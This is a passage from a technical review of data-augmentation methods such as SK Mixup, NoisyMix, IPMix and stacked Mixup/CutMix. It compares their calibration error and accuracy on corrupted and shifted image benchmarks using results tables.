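| Training | CIFAR-10 clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C accuracy | CIFAR-10-C ECE | CIFAR-100 clean ECE | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE |
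|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3 | 72.4 | 21.8 | 14.3 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixup | 2.2 | 77.5 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 53.2 | 17.7 |
| RankMixup | 2.9 | 73.4 | 19.2 | 11.7 | 47.4 | 31.0 |
| Double blending | 2.3 | 76.2 | 15.5 | 9.6 | 53.4 | 23.0 |
| RegMixup | 1.6 | 80.9 | 9.9 | 6.7 | 55.5 | 17.0 |
| SK Mixup | 2.2 | 79.3 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 55.0 | 9.9 |
| SK RegMixup | 2.4 | 81.7 | 5.9 | 4.3 | 58.0 | 6.9 |

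SK Mixup's ECE was 7 to 8 points lower than Mixup's on both corrupted sets, but its accuracy was only about 2 points higher, so most of the gain must come from a change in confidence. The two methods had the same ECE on clean CIFAR-10, and a test on clean images alone would not have shown the difference.

Temperature scaling could still shrink this lead. If SK Mixup's clean ECE of 2.2% reflects underconfidence, scaling would raise its confidence on corrupted images too. The paper reports scaled scores only for clean images, where SK Mixup avoids the penalty that Wang and colleagues found for ordinary Mixup. On CIFAR-10, scaled ECE was 0.5% for SK Mixup, 0.6% for the baseline and 1.5% for Mixup. On CIFAR-100, it was 1.1%, 1.8% and 2.6%, respectively.

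RankMixup stayed close to the baseline on both corrupted sets, as one would expect from a penalty that does not directly lower confidence. The retest did not reproduce its result on clean CIFAR-100 images. Noh and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.5% or 4.4% with a ResNet-101, depending on the version, but the retest gave 11.7% with their published code and settings.

SK Mixup's advantage over Mixup nearly disappears on renditions and selected photographs. The next table gives unscaled ECE in percent for a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer (ViT).

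| Training | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A, ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R, ViT | ImageNet-A, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.8 | 43.0 | 35.9 | 45.0 |
| Mixup | 19.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 | 41.1 |
| RankMixup | 24.8 | 43.8 | 37.4 | 46.8 |
| Double blending | 17.8 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 41.8 |
| SK Mixup | 19.9 | 36.9 | 28.6 | 39.3 |
| SK RegMixup | 18.4 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 38.3 |

SK Mixup is within 2 points of Mixup in every column, and slightly worse on ImageNet-R with the ResNet-50. SK RegMixup is best in three columns, and double blending is best in the other. The paper gives no spread over runs for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

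In this test, the ResNet-50 baseline classified 22.3% of ImageNet-R images correctly, compared with about 36% in other papers. The test probably used all 1,000 class outputs instead of the 200 relevant ones, so its scores are not comparable with theirs. Within the test, Mixup lowered calibration error on ImageNet-R, as it did in the NoisyMix and RegMixup papers, which is further reason to doubt the published Mixup scores above 40%.

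SK Mixup is also fairly fast to train. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR, it took 28 seconds per epoch, compared with 17 for Mixup, 32 for RegMixup, 46 for double blending and 78 for RankMixup.

### Generating images between two classes

Mixup's blended images look like double exposures, which a classifier never receives in use. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Starting from the same noise each time, the model generates images of one class, of another, and of mixtures of the two. Across the series, a cat might gradually turn into a dog while the layout of the picture stays much the same.

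The requested mixture is not a reliable label, because an image requested as half cat and half dog may look almost entirely like a cat. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate the label with CLIP. They take the average CLIP features of each class and find where the generated image falls on the line between the two averages. If that position is u, with 0 at one class and 1 at the other, the new label share is

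λ = 1/(1 + exp(−s(u − 1/2))),

where s is a fixed scale. With s = 10, for example, a position of 0.6 gives a share of 0.73. The training penalty is the squared difference between the network's probabilities and these labels. Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalties fit sharp and soft labels unevenly.

If the estimated labels are accurate, the network should learn to assign low confidence only to ambiguous images. But if s is too small, the labels will be too soft and could cause underconfidence, as in Mixup. The diffusion model and CLIP also add information from their own training data. Isolating the benefit of the soft labels would require training a second network on the same generated images with hard labels.

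*InstructMixup* measures calibration only on clean images, so it does not help a user choose a method for use under shift.

### NoisyMix

NoisyMix combines Mixup, AugMix and added noise. Erichson and colleagues blend pairs of images, or the network's internal features for them, and blend the labels in the same proportions. They then multiply and shift the blend by random noise:

x = (1 + σ_1·ξ_1)·[λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j] + σ_2·ξ_2,

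where ξ_1 and ξ_2 are random and σ_1 and σ_2 set the noise strength. A Jensen-Shannon term compares the network's outputs for this blend with its outputs for a blend of AugMix copies of the same two images. Both the blended labels and this term can lower confidence.

Erichson and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100-C, but measured only accuracy. The full method reached 71.9%, compared with 47.4% for the baseline. Removing feature mixing lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, removing the Jensen-Shannon term by 3.3 and removing the noise by 2.6. Training on AugMix images without any of these additions gave 64.0% accuracy.

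Training on noise also gives NoisyMix an advantage on the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy lead over AugMix on ImageNet-C is 4.0 points, but only 1.9 when the noise corruptions are excluded.

NoisyMix was well calibrated on ImageNet-R, but the NoisyMix network that Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 was strongly underconfident. This may be because the ImageNet-R images are harder. NoisyMix classified less than half of them correctly, so low confidence matched its accuracy there, but it classified more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly.

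Evidence conflicts on whether feature mixing explains the low error on ImageNet-R. Manifold Mixup also did well in that comparison, but *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* reports an ECE of 19.7% for it on ImageNet-R, slightly worse than Mixup's. The results may conflict because the outputs and training differed. Until someone resolves this, neither low score is a safe reason to choose feature mixing.

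### IPMix

IPMix keeps the original label, so it can lower confidence only by making training images harder. It builds on AugMix and PixMix:

1. Make three copies of the training image. For each copy, choose at random between ordinary operations, as in AugMix, and mixing.
2. If the choice is ordinary operations, apply one to three of them. If it is mixing, carry out one to three rounds, each of which mixes a fractal or an altered copy into a patch or the whole image.
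3. Add the three results together with random weights and blend the sum with the original image.

Each mixing round adds the two images, multiplies them, or randomly takes each pixel or each colour value from one of them. Patches are either squares or long, thin strips.

The way IPMix arranges these operations affects calibration more than accuracy. Huang and colleagues compared three arrangements with a ResNeXt on CIFAR-100. Applying the operations in a single sequence gave almost the same error on clean images as averaging three copies (18.2% against 18.3%) and a slightly lower error on corrupted images. But the single sequence had an RMS calibration error of 13.5%, compared with 3.8% for the averaged version.

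They also removed one component at a time. The table gives RMS calibration errors in percent for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on the other datasets. The CIFAR-100 scores appear to be for clean images, because the baseline's 14.6% matches the clean score in the PixMix paper.

| Version | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPMix | 2.8 | 7.1 | 30.0 |
| No patch mixing | 4.6 | 7.8 | 31.1 |
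| No whole-image mixing | 8.2 | 8.2 | 32.4 |
| No ordinary operations | 8.6 | 8.8 | 33.5 |

Every component helped on every dataset, but removing components did little harm on ImageNet-C, where even the worst version kept 3.2 points of the full method's 4.9-point gain over the baseline. On CIFAR-100, the full method's calibration error of 2.8% is small enough to arise by chance if each bin held 100 predictions, but errors of 8.2% and 8.6% are too large.

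None of the components that Huang and colleagues removed from IPMix explains its lead over PixMix on ImageNet-A. IPMix without patches closely resembles PixMix but still scores 31.1%, compared with 44.0% for PixMix (lower is better). The remaining differences include averaging several copies and picking pixels at random, neither of which Huang and colleagues tested there.

RMS calibration error on CIFAR-100 ranged from 2.8% to 5.4% across six collections of mixed-in pictures, including fractals and computer-generated contours. It varied more between networks, from 2.8% for the smaller Wide ResNet to 6.4% for a larger one. On a small vision transformer, IPMix had about the same calibration error as PixMix (5.3% against 4.9%) but misclassified far fewer images (32.6% against 48.7%). Training with IPMix took about 16% longer than standard training.

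### What each calibration test covered

| Method | Labels | Calibration under shift | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMixup | hard, with a penalty on the order of confidences | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, in a later paper | clean images only |
| SK Mixup | blended, more strongly for similar pairs | CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A | clean images only |
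| NoisyMix | blended | ImageNet-R, and CIFAR-10-C in a later paper | not reported for ImageNet-R |
| IPMix | original | ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A | not reported |

### Stacking several augmentations

Applying several methods to the same images might add up their gains. Huang and colleagues tried this with a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100. The calibration scores again appear to be for clean images, and all figures are in percent.

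| Training | Error, clean | Error, CIFAR-100-C | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.3 | 50.0 | 14.6 |
| Mixup | 20.5 | 45.9 | 10.5 |
| CutMix | 20.3 | 50.0 | 9.3 |
| AugMix | 20.6 | 33.3 | 6.3 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 20.2 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| AugMix, then Mixup, then CutMix | 23.4 | 50.1 | 25.6 |
| AugMix, then Mixup or CutMix at random | 22.6 | 40.6 | 19.0 |
| AugMix, with Mixup in the first half of training and CutMix in the second | 21.1 | 37.6 | 7.2 |

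Mixup and CutMix each improved calibration, but combining them made it much worse than the baseline's and hardly changed accuracy. Adding AugMix to the pair raised calibration error further and eliminated the accuracy gain that AugMix alone gave on corrupted images. No combination matched AugMix alone in calibration or in accuracy on corrupted images.

Underconfidence probably explains the 22.7-point RMS error of the network trained with Mixup and CutMix. This is inferred, because RMS error does not distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence, and Huang and colleagues do not report mean confidence. The network was 79.8% accurate, so overconfidence of 22.7 points on every prediction would require an impossible mean confidence of 102.5%. Very uneven overconfidence could still produce the error, but soft labels make underconfidence more plausible.

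Stacking makes labels softer because it blends labels that are already blended. Suppose Mixup produces one image labelled 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog", and another labelled 0.7 "fox" and 0.3 "horse". If CutMix then covers a quarter of the first image with a patch of the second, the label becomes 0.525 "cat", 0.225 "dog", 0.175 "fox" and 0.075 "horse". With α = 1 for both methods and one Mixup weight per batch, the largest share averages about 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.54, compared with 0.75 for Mixup alone.

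However, softer labels cannot be the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues repeated the three-way combination with α between 0.2 and 0.5. At α = 0.2, the largest share of the label averages about 0.7, but the calibration error was still 25.3%. Choosing Mixup or CutMix at random, which never blends a label twice, still gave a calibration error of 19.0%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the combined changes distort the images too much for the network to learn useful features.

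Methods can also be combined without blending any label twice. SK RegMixup, which uses SK Mixup's blends in RegMixup's added penalty, had the lowest ECE on both corrupted CIFAR sets in its comparison. If Mixup and CutMix are stacked on the same image, it helps to check the signed gap on clean images first. If the network is underconfident by a similar amount throughout, temperature scaling may remove most of the calibration error on clean images, as it did for RankMixup trained with a large margin.
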